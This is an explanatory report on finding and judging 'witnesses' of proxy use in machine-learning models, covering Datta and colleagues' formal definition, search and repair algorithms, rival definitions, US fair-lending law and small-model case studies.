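# Human-interpretable witnesses of proxy use in machine-learning models

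## Proxies, explanations and the people who read them

A machine-learning model is a program whose rules come from past data rather than from a programmer. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and shops to choose who sees which advertisement. Law or company policy often forbids basing these decisions on certain traits, called protected attributes, such as race, sex or health status. Even when a protected attribute is left out of the data, a model can compute a substitute for it, called a proxy, from the data that remain. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find the part of a model that does this, which they call a witness, and to show it to someone who can judge whether the use is acceptable.

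### A loan model without race in it

A bank might train a model on the files of past borrowers. Each file lists the borrower's features (income, zip code, length of credit history) and whether they repaid. The bank deletes race from every file before training. Training searches for patterns that link the features to repayment, and the finished model turns a new applicant's features into a score. In a segregated city, zip code still carries much of the same information as race, so a model that learns to favour some zip codes can sort applicants by race almost as well as if race were still in the files.

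This strategy of deletion is called blindness, or fairness through unawareness. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) notes that few researchers favour it, because machine learning can effectively recreate the missing attribute. A single feature can be enough, as when a first name on a résumé reveals gender, but sometimes it takes a combination, such as a person's browsing history (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). Combinations are harder to catch for a bank that checks its features one at a time.

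The usual check for proxies, measuring each feature's average correlation with the protected attribute, can miss even a single feature that acts as a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a feature that equals 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If those members are few, the average correlation can be too low to flag the feature. But a value of 1 still identifies them as members with certainty, and a flexible model can treat them differently on that basis. Sharma works for the lender Upstart and so has a practical interest in such checks.

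Deleting a protected attribute can leave very different amounts of information about it in the remaining data. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed gender from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and trained additional models to predict it from the other columns. The best model scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and age and marital status were the strongest predictors. The researchers treat this as proof that blinding a model to gender does not work. But the signal is weak, and being able to partly predict gender from the data does not establish that the model predicting default infers it.

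A model that neither receives a protected attribute nor reconstructs it may still make inaccurate predictions about a group, and a search for proxies will not find that problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a financial technology company and found that a model without race and gender misjudged the risk of some groups. Adding both attributes corrected the estimates. It would also have lowered approvals for Black borrowers by 3 percentage points and raised them for women by 1.5. US fair lending law does not permit a model that uses these attributes.

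Tschantz separates two sentences that are easy to run together. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes the data: the two go together. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes the model. Almost every feature has some association with some protected attribute, and an auditor who stops at the first sentence can go "proxy fishing", in Tschantz's phrase, and accuse a great many features. Proxy use needs more: the model has to compute the proxy, and the result has to affect the output. (The word "proxy" has another sense, which is not the subject here: a measurable stand-in for the quantity one wants to predict, as when the cost of a patient's care stands in for the need for it, or, in Tschantz's parole example, reconviction stands in for reoffending.)

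### What an inspector can see

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, describe four versions of the bank's rule. The first tests race directly. The second tests whether the applicant lives in one of the mostly white zip codes. The third also tests zip code, but favours a set (suburbs, say) that includes both mostly white and mostly black areas and has no association with race. In the fourth, the bank again favours the mostly white zip codes but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline, so that offers no longer differ by race.

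An inspector with black-box access can only feed inputs to the model and read its outputs. The inspector can detect the first version by changing the applicant's race, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the output changes, and can detect the second by comparing offers across races. The third and fourth are much harder to tell apart, because in both of them zip code affects the outcome and race has no association with it. Only the fourth contains a step that sorts applicants into white and black areas. An inspector can find that step with white-box access, which allows inspection of the model's internal computation.

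The inspector needs the model itself and a representative dataset that includes the protected attribute. Many companies never collect that attribute, so the inspector may have to infer it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) is the earlier of the two companion papers. Its method is therefore meant for an internal auditor or a trusted third party, and it assumes that the company supplies accurate information and does not try to evade the analysis.

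Even an inspector with full access to a model may not be able to read what they find. Some models are readable, such as a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the features. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter, describes a scorecard for the risk of rearrest that a judge can work out by hand from three features: age at release, number of prior arrests, and whether one of them was for a misdemeanour. A neural network, by contrast, is a long sequence of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights fixed during training, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results on. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations. An inspector with white-box access can print every activation for any applicant, but none of them has to correspond to anything people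 have a word for. The chapter describes such networks as generally opaque even to experts.

### Three demands on a witness

In the second version of the bank's rule, the witness is the test for white zip codes, because its result is associated with race and changing the result changes who gets a loan. Formal definitions quantify both conditions. For a person who has to judge the case, a witness must also be faithful (it identifies what actually drove the output), localised (it picks out a particular part of the model) and understandable to its reader. An explanation can meet any two of these requirements without meeting the third.

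A case from student lending shows how an explanation can be specific and clear but not faithful. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the lender Earnest, alleges that the company's scorecard for refinancing loans used the average default rate of the applicant's college until September 2017, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. According to the settlement, employees who declined an applicant by hand chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational variables such as the college's default rate, and when the true reason was missing, the employee chose another. An applicant could therefore receive a clear, specific reason that was wrong. Earnest denied the allegations. Software can produce the same fault when auditors who cannot see inside a model train a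 simple one to imitate it and use the imitation to explain the original, as they often do. *Explainability* warns that the imitation may rely on sex even if the original never did.

The explanation "zip code affects the decision" would be true of the bank's model and easy to understand, but a reviewer could not use it to approve or reject the model. It is equally true of the harmless third version of the rule and of the second and fourth, because it names the whole input but leaves out what the model does with it.

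An explanation can also be accurate without being understandable. If the bank replaced its rule with a neural network, an inspector might find 400 activations whose weighted sum tracks race and which change the network's decisions when altered. The list of 400 weights would be accurate and would locate the proxy exactly, but a loan officer reading it could not tell whether the network had picked up residential segregation, differences in income or something nobody had thought of. The decision about whether to allow the proxy may depend on which of these it is.

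Shortening the list enough for a person to read brings back a milder form of the first problem. *Explainability* points out that several partial explanations of the same prediction can all be correct yet convey different information. An explanation of a declined loan that mentions debt but omits zip code may be true, and the reader would still miss the proxy.

### Four readers

"Understandable" depends on the reader, and the readers of these explanations have different things to decide.

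The person affected by a decision has to decide whether to contest it, or what to change before trying again. An explanation of their own case is usually enough for this. In an example from *Explainability*, a defendant who learns that a risk score used the wrong age has grounds for an appeal without knowing anything about the rest of the model. It is harder to tell from one such explanation whether the model relies on a proxy across thousands of cases.

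A compliance reviewer decides whether a proxy use may stay. The 2017 papers call this role the "normative judgment oracle" and leave its decisions to human experts. Datta and colleagues suggest that company compliance teams of specialists in law, ethics and technology might do this work. Human review is necessary because many proxy uses are defensible. For example, income may be a proxy for health, but a lender still has good reason to consider it.

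Lenders already make such judgements, mostly about inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Reviewers commonly ask whether each feature in a model has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then test whether it correlates strongly with a prohibited trait. Many institutions end up with green, yellow and red lists: green features have a defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones may not enter a model. Such a list would not reveal a proxy that a model assembles from several green features. A reviewer who flags a feature only when some of its values make group membership 95 percent certain will also tend to miss proxies for small minorities. By Sharma's calculation, the feature must supply evidence of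 19 to 1 for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 to 1 for a group that makes up 3 percent.

The question a reviewer must answer also depends on the law, which is changing in the United States. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute or a proxy for it. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that has unequal results without sufficient justification. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule under which the main federal credit law no longer supports disparate impact claims. The new official commentary covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people by protected characteristic, according to the text reproduced in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity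 Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Black and colleagues say that courts have consistently read the statute itself as prohibiting disparate impact, whatever the regulation provides.

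The shift matters for witnesses because a witness can establish what a model computes but not what anyone intended. However, a lender that keeps a model after seeing the witness may find it harder to claim ignorance.

An outside auditor, such as a regulator's examiner, has to decide whether to believe the institution's own account, so faithfulness matters most. In lending, the people Black and colleagues interviewed named examinations, well ahead of private lawsuits, as the main reason their firms did specific pieces of fairness work. They also complained that regulators had never said exactly which measures to use.

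Developers, who have to decide what to change in a model, can use technical detail that would be useless to an applicant, and debugging is the most common use of explanation tools. In lending, however, many institutions keep race and ethnicity data away from the people who build models, for fear that the data will end up in the models. Some also withhold the results of bias tests. One engineer told Black and colleagues that developers would hear only that they had to change the model, not how. Another institution let its developers run an automatic bias estimator but capped the number of runs, because enough runs could reveal the demographic information indirectly. A witness would show developers where to look, but it would also disclose which part of the model tracks race, which is close to what these firms are trying to withhold.

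Readability was not much of a problem for the models Datta and colleagues tested in 2017. They worked with decision trees, linear models and random forests (collections of trees), and reported "largely human-interpretable witnesses", including a single condition on how long a student studies. They thought more complex models might require further methods from interpretable machine learning, and they expected deep neural networks to need new kinds of abstraction because of their size. Nine years later, the question is whether those methods have produced witnesses that any of these four readers can use.

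## The formal definition of proxy use and its witness

Whether people can read a witness depends on how a witness is defined. Datta and colleagues treat a model as the text of a program, and a witness as a piece of that text. They took this approach because they proved that no definition based purely on a model's behaviour can have all four of the properties they thought any definition of proxy use should have.

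### Four retailers

In 2012 the American department store Target drew criticism for using shopping histories to infer which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. Datta and colleagues adapt the case into four imaginary retailers, corresponding to the four versions of the bank's rule. For simplicity, suppose that half the customers are pregnant and that each customer buys one of four equally popular products. Only pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, and only the others buy alcohol or camping gear. Half of each group is highly engaged, meaning they look at advertisements.

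| Retailer | Who gets ads for baby products | Pregnant customers who get ads | Other customers who get ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Customers whose pharmacy record shows a pregnancy | 100% | 0% |
| Inferred | Buyers of vitamins or lotion | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless | Buyers of vitamins or alcohol | 50% | 50% |
| Masked | Highly engaged buyers of vitamins or lotion, and less engaged buyers of alcohol or camping gear | 50% | 50% |

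The retailer loses very little by masking its targeting, because the pregnant customers it skips would not have looked at the ads, and the non-pregnant customers who receive them will not look at them either.

As with the bank, an inspector who cannot see inside the model can detect the explicit retailer by changing the pharmacy record and the inferred one by comparing ad rates. Neither test distinguishes the harmless retailer from the masked one, because a different purchase can change the ad in both models and the ad rates are equal in both.

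The inspector could still catch the masked retailer by comparing pregnant customers with others within a subgroup. Among highly engaged customers, the retailer advertises to everyone who is pregnant and nobody else. But the inspector would have to know to divide customers by engagement. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million subgroups, and some of these will show a difference by chance. Datta and colleagues call the task "non-trivial" for black-box methods and look inside the model instead.

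### Cutting a program in two

A decomposition splits a program p into two smaller programs, p1 and p2. The part suspected of being a proxy is p1, and p2 is p with a blank, u, in place of p1. Filling the blank with p1 restores p. For the masked retailer, p1 can be the question "did this customer buy vitamins or lotion?" Then p2 is the rule "if u is yes, advertise when engagement is high; if u is no, advertise when engagement is low".

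In the strict version of the definition, p has proxy use of a protected attribute Z if some decomposition meets two conditions. The result of p1 and the value of Z must determine each other with certainty, and a different value of u must change the output for at least one input. Datta and colleagues find the first condition too strict, because real proxies are imperfect, and the second too lax, because a single unusual input should not be enough to show that a proxy matters. They therefore replace both conditions with measurements.

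Association measures how well the result of p1 (call it X) and the attribute Z predict each other:

d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known, H(X|Z) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The value of d is 1 if X and Z determine each other, because no uncertainty remains once either is known, and 0 if they are independent. Relabelling the values doesn't change d, so a test that outputs "no" for every pregnant customer and "yes" for everyone else is as good a proxy as its opposite.

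Influence measures how often p1 makes a difference. Draw two people at random, x and x′. Run the model on x, then run it again with everything about x unchanged except that the result of p1 comes from x′. Influence is the probability that the output changes:

influence = Pr[ p2(x, p1(x)) ≠ p2(x, p1(x′)) ]

A program has (epsilon, delta)-proxy use of Z if some decomposition has an association of at least epsilon and an influence above delta. That decomposition is the witness. (The printed definition applies the association test to the whole program p, but the surrounding argument requires p1.)

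For the masked retailer, the output as a whole has association 0 with pregnancy, because half of each group gets ads. The purchase test inside the model has association 1. The test's influence is 0.5, because its result differs for a randomly drawn second customer half the time, and whenever it does, the ad decision flips. The harmless retailer's purchase test, "vitamins or alcohol?", also has influence 0.5, but its association with pregnancy is 0.

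The even split in engagement is an addition to the original example. Datta and colleagues specify only that engagement is independent of pregnancy, which is not enough to hide the scheme. If 70 percent of customers were highly engaged, 70 percent of pregnant customers and 30 percent of other customers would get ads, and an inspector comparing the groups would notice the difference.

In that case, the output's association would be only 0.06. The scale is compressed at the low end, so a yes-or-no proxy that splits the population evenly and agrees with the attribute 80 percent of the time scores only 0.16. Such a proxy scores about 0.36 if it agrees 90 percent of the time, and 0.55 if it agrees 95 percent of the time. Anyone who reads the score as a percentage will overlook strong proxies. In the companion paper's case study of firefighter promotion exams, Datta and colleagues treat values of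 0.051 and 0.060 as revealing.

If p1 singles out a small group, its influence is necessarily low. For example, if p1 singles out 3 percent of people, two random people differ on it less than 6 percent of the time, so its influence cannot exceed 0.06 even if it decides the outcome for everyone in that group. Using the same delta for all groups therefore protects small groups less.

### Why association has to run both ways

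The concern is that purchases predict pregnancy, but Datta and colleagues also require that pregnancy predict purchases. They require both directions because a model with enough input features can nearly always predict any protected attribute from all of them taken together. If one direction were enough, the full set of inputs would count as a proxy in almost every model. They give the example of a zip code whose last digit alone tracks race. The whole code predicts race perfectly well, but race does not predict the whole code, so the definition counts only the last digit as a proxy, and only in a model that uses it.

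The requirement is a matter of degree. In the four-product shop, the complete purchase record determines pregnancy, but pregnancy only narrows the purchase to two of the four products, so the record scores 0.5. The harmless retailer's model takes that record as input, and the record's influence is also 0.5, so an auditor who set epsilon at 0.4 would flag the harmless retailer. With 1,000 equally popular products, the record would score about 0.1. How well the definition separates a proxy from the raw input that contains it therefore depends on how finely the input is divided.

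Tschantz gives the contrasting example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A member's locker number reveals their sex, but knowing their sex is little help in predicting which of many lockers they have. The two-way measure therefore rates the locker number a poor proxy, although people usually want a proxy to reveal its target. Datta and his co-authors replied, in correspondence that Tschantz reports, that a model can use the locker number to compute a proxy, namely the locker room. That answer fits their theory well, since they are looking for computations rather than features. It is less helpful for another example, in which a model uses the locker room to predict which exit of the building a member would like to be picked up at. The definition counts this as proxy use because the locker room is a two-way proxy for sex and influences the output. But the locker room is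 obviously useful for this prediction for a reason unrelated to sex, so a reviewer would have to dismiss the witness by hand.

### Four properties that cannot all hold

The choice of program text rests on an impossibility theorem. Datta and colleagues list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have if it depends only on what a model computes and not on how someone wrote it down:

- Explicit use: if the protected attribute is itself an input and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use of it.
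- Preprocessing: if a model has proxy use, it still has proxy use after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always reproduces that input from the others.
- Dummy: adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference to the verdict.
- Independence: if the inputs carry no information about the protected attribute, the model does not have proxy use of it.

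Each sounds obvious. Preprocessing does the most work, because it captures the idea that inferring a trait is as bad as being told it.

The proof uses three binary variables. X and Z are independent fair coin flips, Z is the protected attribute, and Y is 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. A model that receives Y and Z and outputs 1 when they differ has proxy use of Z by explicit use, because changing Z changes the output. By the dummy property, the model still has proxy use of Z if X is added as an input that it ignores. Since X and Z always determine Y, preprocessing allows a calculation from X and Z to replace Y, and the model still has proxy use of Z.

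But the model now compares X with Z, and then compares the result with Z again. The two comparisons cancel, so the output is X. Z no longer affects the output, so we can remove it by the dummy property. The remaining model receives X, a coin flip unrelated to Z, and outputs it unchanged. The first three properties imply that this model has proxy use of Z, which contradicts the independence property.

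The problem arises when Z cancels out. "Compare X with Z, then compare with Z again" computes the same function as "X", but the program text is different. The longer program contains Z twice, and swapping in another person's value at one of those places changes the output, so it has a decomposition that can serve as a witness, while the shorter program has none. Datta and colleagues restate all four properties for program text, where cancelling terms remain unless someone deletes them, and show that their definition satisfies all four together. The textual versions of explicit use and preprocessing generate the strict definition. An influential input that is a proxy counts as proxy use, and so does any program produced by replacing that input with the calculation behind it.

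The price is that two programs with identical behaviour can get different verdicts. The masked retailer could reorder its rule to ask about engagement first: if engagement is high, advertise to buyers of vitamins or lotion; if it is low, advertise to buyers of alcohol or camping gear. Every customer gets the same treatment as before. The text now contains two purchase tests with different wording, and each one matters for only half of the customers, so each has an influence of 0.25 instead of 0.5. With epsilon at 0.9 and delta at 0.3, the original program has proxy use and the reordered one does not. (Had the retailer worded both tests identically, the definition would have let them count as a single piece, with an influence of 0.5.)

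A company that wanted to escape detection could exploit this ambiguity. Datta and colleagues concede in the companion paper that "an intentional adversary" can subvert the method, which is why it assumes the company is honest. The ambiguity is less of a problem for an honest company, because the model's text is written by a training algorithm that isn't designed to hide anything. Still, two training runs could produce equivalent models with different witnesses.

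### Searching the text

Once the program text is fixed, a search can find witnesses by trying every piece of it. Datta and colleagues first translate the model into a small language of arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else statements. A decision tree becomes nested if-then-else statements. A linear classifier becomes a single statement that returns 1 if the weighted sum of the features is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A random forest becomes a sum of trees.

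1. List every sub-expression of the program. The program "if x + y ≤ 0 then 1, otherwise 0" has eight: the whole statement, its condition, the two possible answers, the sum x + y, the 0 on the other side of the comparison, x, and y. If an expression occurs in several places, as often happens in forests, every combination of those places is a separate candidate.
2. For each candidate p1, put a blank in its place to get p2.
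3. Run p1 on every person in the dataset, tabulate the results against the protected attribute, and compute the association.
4. If the association reaches epsilon, estimate the influence by swapping results between pairs of people.
5. Report every decomposition that passes both thresholds.

Computing influence exactly requires all pairs, and a dataset of 48,000 people has 2.3 billion of them. In practice, a random sample is enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows that about 18,400 pairs give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95 percent confidence, however large the dataset. The calculation can skip people whose inputs never lead the program to p1, since replacing a result that the program does not use cannot change its output.

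Testing thousands of pieces against the same data will turn up some associations by chance. One safeguard is to split the data repeatedly into two parts, search one part, confirm the findings on the other, and keep only those that recur. Datta and colleagues also describe a significance test that corrects for the number of pieces, but it tests against complete independence rather than a chosen epsilon. They leave the general version to later work.

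Datta and colleagues prove that the search is sound, meaning every decomposition it reports passes the thresholds, and complete, meaning it finds every decomposition that does. Both guarantees concern the definition as applied to one program text, one way of decomposing it, one pair of thresholds and one population. An empty report therefore does not establish that a model is free of proxy discrimination. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the companion paper, where they describe completeness as relative to "an incomplete definition".

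Whether a model has a witness can depend on which population's records the auditor uses. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with a protected attribute is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. A hiring model that uses the feature might be sold worldwide but have most of its customers in Atlanta. An auditor who has to infer the protected attribute also makes the inference that the audit is meant to prevent. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that the purpose is different, and compare it to a search engine that infers suicide risk to show prevention resources.

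The search time depends on how many pieces the text has. A decision tree ten levels deep has a couple of thousand at most, which can be checked quickly. Sums can take far longer because the order of their terms is arbitrary, so the method has to treat every subset of terms as a possible piece. Otherwise it would miss a proxy made of the first and third terms because the second stands between them. A linear model with 30 terms has about a billion subsets. At a thousandth of a second each, checking them would take twelve days, and for 50 terms it would take more than 35,000 years.

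Even a completed search can miss a proxy that is split into many weak ones. If the masked retailer divided its customers into ten equal segments and wrote a differently worded purchase test for each, each test would have an influence of only 0.05, but together the tests would determine who gets ads. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that many weak proxies with different texts can add up to a strong one. Detecting them would require a much larger search, over candidates that combine several separate expressions.

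Both problems are worst in deep neural networks. The little language can express a network, since a network is arithmetic, but Datta and colleagues note that the resulting program would be prohibitively large. A single unit that adds up 1,000 weighted numbers has 2^1000 subsets of terms, a number with 302 digits, and a network has many such units. There is also little reason to expect a network's proxy to be located in one place.

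### What other definitions make of the same retailers

Other researchers have defined proxy discrimination differently, and the harmless and masked retailers show how widely the definitions vary. The table applies each definition to the four-product shop. If a definition requires a suspected proxy, the table uses the purchase record.

| Test | What it examines | Harmless retailer | Masked retailer |
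|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues, epsilon above 0.5 | Pieces of the model's text | Passes | Fails |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Overall effect of changing the purchase | Fails | Passes |
| Unequal outcomes | Ad rates by group | Passes | Passes |
| Sharma | The purchase record, without the model | Fails | Fails |

The second row comes from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017). They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. A proxy is any variable downstream of the protected attribute that the analyst chooses to label as one, such as a name or the language spoken at home. They prefer to reason about proxies because an experimenter can easily change the name on an application but can't change the applicant's race. A model is free of proxy discrimination if its outputs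 have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives the proxy.

In the masked model, setting a customer's purchase to either vitamins or camping gear produces an ad half the time, depending on engagement. The purchase therefore has no overall effect, and the masked retailer passes. The harmless retailer fails because, in its model, vitamins always produce an ad and lotion never does. The result also depends on which variable the analyst labels the proxy. The harmless retailer would pass too if the proxy were "bought a product associated with pregnancy" instead of the full purchase record. Kilbertus and colleagues offer a stricter variant that compares people with the same other features. Because this variant holds engagement fixed, the masked retailer fails it.

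They deliberately accept cancellation. Suppose the language an applicant speaks at home, P, lowers their score X on a written test, so that X contains a term βP. A model that uses only X still reflects the effect of language, so it fails their criterion even though it omits the language feature. A model that uses X − βP removes that effect and passes. If language is closely enough associated with the protected attribute, Datta and colleagues would find a witness in the corrected model, because the term βP appears in its text and affects the output. Which verdict is better seems to depend on the case. The correction for language looks like a remedy and the masked retailer's cancellation looks like a trick, though both make the overall effect of the proxy zero.

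Kilbertus and colleagues also prove a limit on tests that rely on data alone. They use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Whether this counts as discrimination depends on whether one accepts department choice as a legitimate route from sex to outcome. The proof gives a causal reading to each of two scenarios from Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro, who had shown that both can generate exactly the same data. In one scenario, the protected attribute reaches the prediction only through an accepted variable, while in the other it also takes another path. Because the data can be identical, no statistic computed from them can distinguish the scenarios. Both 2017 theories therefore need something beyond the data, either the program text or a correct causal graph. An auditor can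 obtain the text from the company, but the graph is a set of assumptions about the world that people may dispute. Kilbertus and colleagues name the need for this graph as the main limitation of their framework, and their paper contains no experiments.

Comparing outcomes by group, as in the third row, flags neither retailer. Tschantz notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has a policy of bringing disparate impact cases only if the final decisions differ between groups. Under that policy, it would not bring such a case against an employer who copied the masked retailer's scheme.

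The framework proposed by Sharma scores features and does not examine the model at all. It looks for the value, or range of values, of a feature at which membership of a group is most concentrated, and flags the feature if the concentration there reaches a threshold. To treat rare and common groups alike, it fixes the strength of evidence B and derives the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

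T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

When B is 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 83 percent for one that makes up a fifth. In the example, everyone who buys vitamins is pregnant, so the purchase record fails whichever retailer reads it. Datta and colleagues deliberately excluded this one-way association.

Measuring the peak instead of the average can detect features that Datta and colleagues' measure would miss. In Sharma's simulations, a feature with a value that strongly indicated group membership but occurred in only 1 percent of people scored 0.92 on the peak measure at the strongest setting. Its mutual information with group membership, the unnormalised form of Datta and colleagues' association, was 0.014, which would be about 0.03 on their scale from 0 to 1. However, the peak measure can miss features that each stay below the threshold but jointly reveal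 the group. Sharma leaves those combinations to tests for disparate impact, while a search through the model's text can find a combination if the model computes it in one place. Such a search could also use the peak measure instead of the average one, though neither Sharma nor Datta and colleagues have tried this.

Tschantz doubts that any of these definitions should prevail over the others. His survey divides proxy discrimination into seven elements. Four are relationships: the proxy predicts the protected attribute, the model uses the proxy, the model does not use the attribute itself, and outcomes differ between groups. The other three concern why those relationships hold: whether use of the proxy causes the unequal outcomes, whether the proxy is used because of its link to the attribute, and whether the model uses the proxy because it could not use the attribute. Datta and colleagues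 require only the first two elements. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Tschantz discusses, ask instead whether the proxy is useful because of its link to the attribute, which would presumably excuse the gym that predicts exits from locker rooms. The philosopher of law Deborah Hellman appears to make intention central. A witness in the 2017 sense does not establish why the proxy is useful or what anyone intended.

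Tschantz concludes that proxy discrimination has no single clear definition, and that researchers who try to define it precisely and eliminate it must either choose an artificially narrow version or prohibit almost all classification. Separating the witness from the reviewer partly answers this objection. A witness is a candidate for the reviewer to judge, so a definition that is too broad takes up the reviewer's time but does not mean the model is at fault. A definition that is too narrow does more damage, because the reviewer never sees the proxies it leaves out.

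## Case studies on small models: from witness to judgement and repair

Datta and colleagues tried out their division of labour between software and a human reviewer on several small models. The software lists every witness above the thresholds, and the reviewer marks each one acceptable or unacceptable. If any is unacceptable, the software edits the model to remove it and searches the edited model again. This repeats until the reviewer has no objections.

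### Repair by constant

A repair replaces part of the program with a constant, a value that is the same for everyone. One option is to replace the proxy itself. If the masked retailer's question "did this customer buy vitamins or lotion?" always returns "yes", purchases no longer matter and ads go to all highly engaged customers. This edit changes the decision for half of all customers, and a smaller one might be enough, so the algorithm of Datta and colleagues also tries replacing pieces inside the proxy. If the proxy is the condition of an if-then-else statement, the algorithm tries both branches and their pieces too. For each candidate, it finds the constant that keeps the model most accurate, then checks whether the edit would bring the witness's association or influence down to the threshold. Of the edits that would, it makes the one that reduces accuracy the least. In a decision tree,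 the best constant is easy to find because it is the most common correct answer among the training records that reach that point.

The procedure does not require retraining the model or knowing how it was trained. Datta and colleagues prove that the loop always ends, because every edit makes the program smaller, and that the final model contains no witness above the thresholds that the reviewer would reject. A repair is always available because replacing the proxy itself always works.

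A repaired model can be worse than the original in ways the thresholds do not cover. In the masked retailer example, suppose epsilon is 0.9, delta is 0.3, and accuracy is measured as agreement with the original model. One of the repairs that lose the least accuracy changes the rule for buyers of vitamins or lotion from "advertise if engagement is high" to "always advertise". Only a quarter of decisions change, and the influence of the purchase test falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is below delta. But the repaired model shows ads for baby products to all pregnant customers and only half of the others, whereas the original treated the two groups equally. The new output has an association of about 0.2 with pregnancy, so the next search does not flag it either. An auditor would have to compare outcomes between the groups again after each repair.

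Repairing a model for one protected attribute may make it worse for another. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), which discusses hiring models, warns that the model with the least proxy power for sex may have more proxy power for race, and suggests choosing the model with the lowest average proxy power across attributes.

Datta and colleagues tested how much repair changes a model's predictions. They trained one decision tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then inserted the second tree at random positions in the first to act as a proxy. The search found the planted tree every time, as the completeness proof guarantees. The share of students whose predictions stayed the same after repair fell linearly as the planted proxy's influence rose.

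Under the definitions, if a proxy outputs "yes" for half the population and affects the decisions for a random 40 percent, its influence is 0.2, and fixing its output changes 20 percent of decisions. Removing a minor proxy therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. Some repairs don't reduce it at all, because the trees contained branches that did not improve accuracy.

Sharma proposes repairing the suspect feature before training. A second model learns a correction for it from the applicant's other features, and the lender's model receives only the corrected version. In California census data, having no high-school diploma was associated with being recorded as "some other race". Including the education feature raised the score of a model predicting income from 0.887 to 0.896, where 0.5 is chance. At the settings that noticeably weakened the proxy, the corrected feature kept between half and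 nine-tenths of that gain. However, the correction makes human review harder, because a reviewer can reason about education level but not about education level plus a number that a neural network computed from the other features.

### Eight witnesses

The table gives the witnesses from the two 2017 papers, roughly as the software printed them.

| What the model predicts or decides | Protected attribute | Witness | Judgement |
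|---|---|---|---|
| High income, after removal of the relationship feature | Marital status | age ≤ 31 and sex = 0 and capital loss ≤ 1882.50 | Repair |
| High income | Gender | relationship ≤ 0.5 | Repair |
| Contraceptive use | Religion | education < 4 | Possibly concerning |
| Failing a class | Alcohol use | study time < 2 | Acceptable |
| Having a student loan | Health | A branch that depends on the number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
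| Having a credit card | Health | income ≤ 33315 | Acceptable |
| Promotion of firefighters | Race | Exam cut-offs for each rank | None given |
| Credit approval | Gender | jobless ≤ 0.5 | Excusable |

Datta and colleagues made these judgements themselves (they "act as the oracle"). No compliance officer, regulator or applicant read a witness. The cases show that small trees can have short witnesses and that the people who built the method could reason about them. The team did not test whether anyone else would understand the witnesses or reach the same verdicts.

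Several of the witnesses would have been hard for an outside reader to interpret because they compare code numbers. In the contraception data, Datta and colleagues describe "education < 4" as below-average education, but the codebook in OpenML's *Contraceptive Method Choice* runs from 1 (low) to 4 (high), so the condition covers every woman below the top level. In the student data, the 2 in "study time < 2" is also a code, and Datta and colleagues translate the condition as at most five hours a week. To interpret "relationship ≤ 0.5", a reader must know how the software numbered the categories. If it numbered them alphabetically, as is common, the condition picks out husbands. Sharma, who ran the peak measure on the same income data, reports the values by name, so a reviewer can see without a codebook that "Relationship = Husband" is a proxy for male and "Relationship = Wife" for female.

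The marital status case is the best argument for looking inside a model. The Adult dataset contains about 48,000 records from the US census, and Datta and colleagues imagined a financial company using it to find high-income customers without inferring whether they were married. They left out marital status, but the tree used relationship status, which gives nearly the same information in more detail. When they removed that too and retrained, the model's predictions were only weakly associated with marital status. An auditor comparing married and unmarried people would probably have stopped there. But the search found the proxy in the table's first row, a combination of age, sex and capital loss with association and influence both at 0.1. In an evenly split population, a yes-or-no proxy with that association matches the attribute about 75 percent of the time.

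Deleting the next suspected proxies would have removed age, sex and capital loss from the whole model, and the retrained model might have used another substitute. The repair left most of the tree unchanged.

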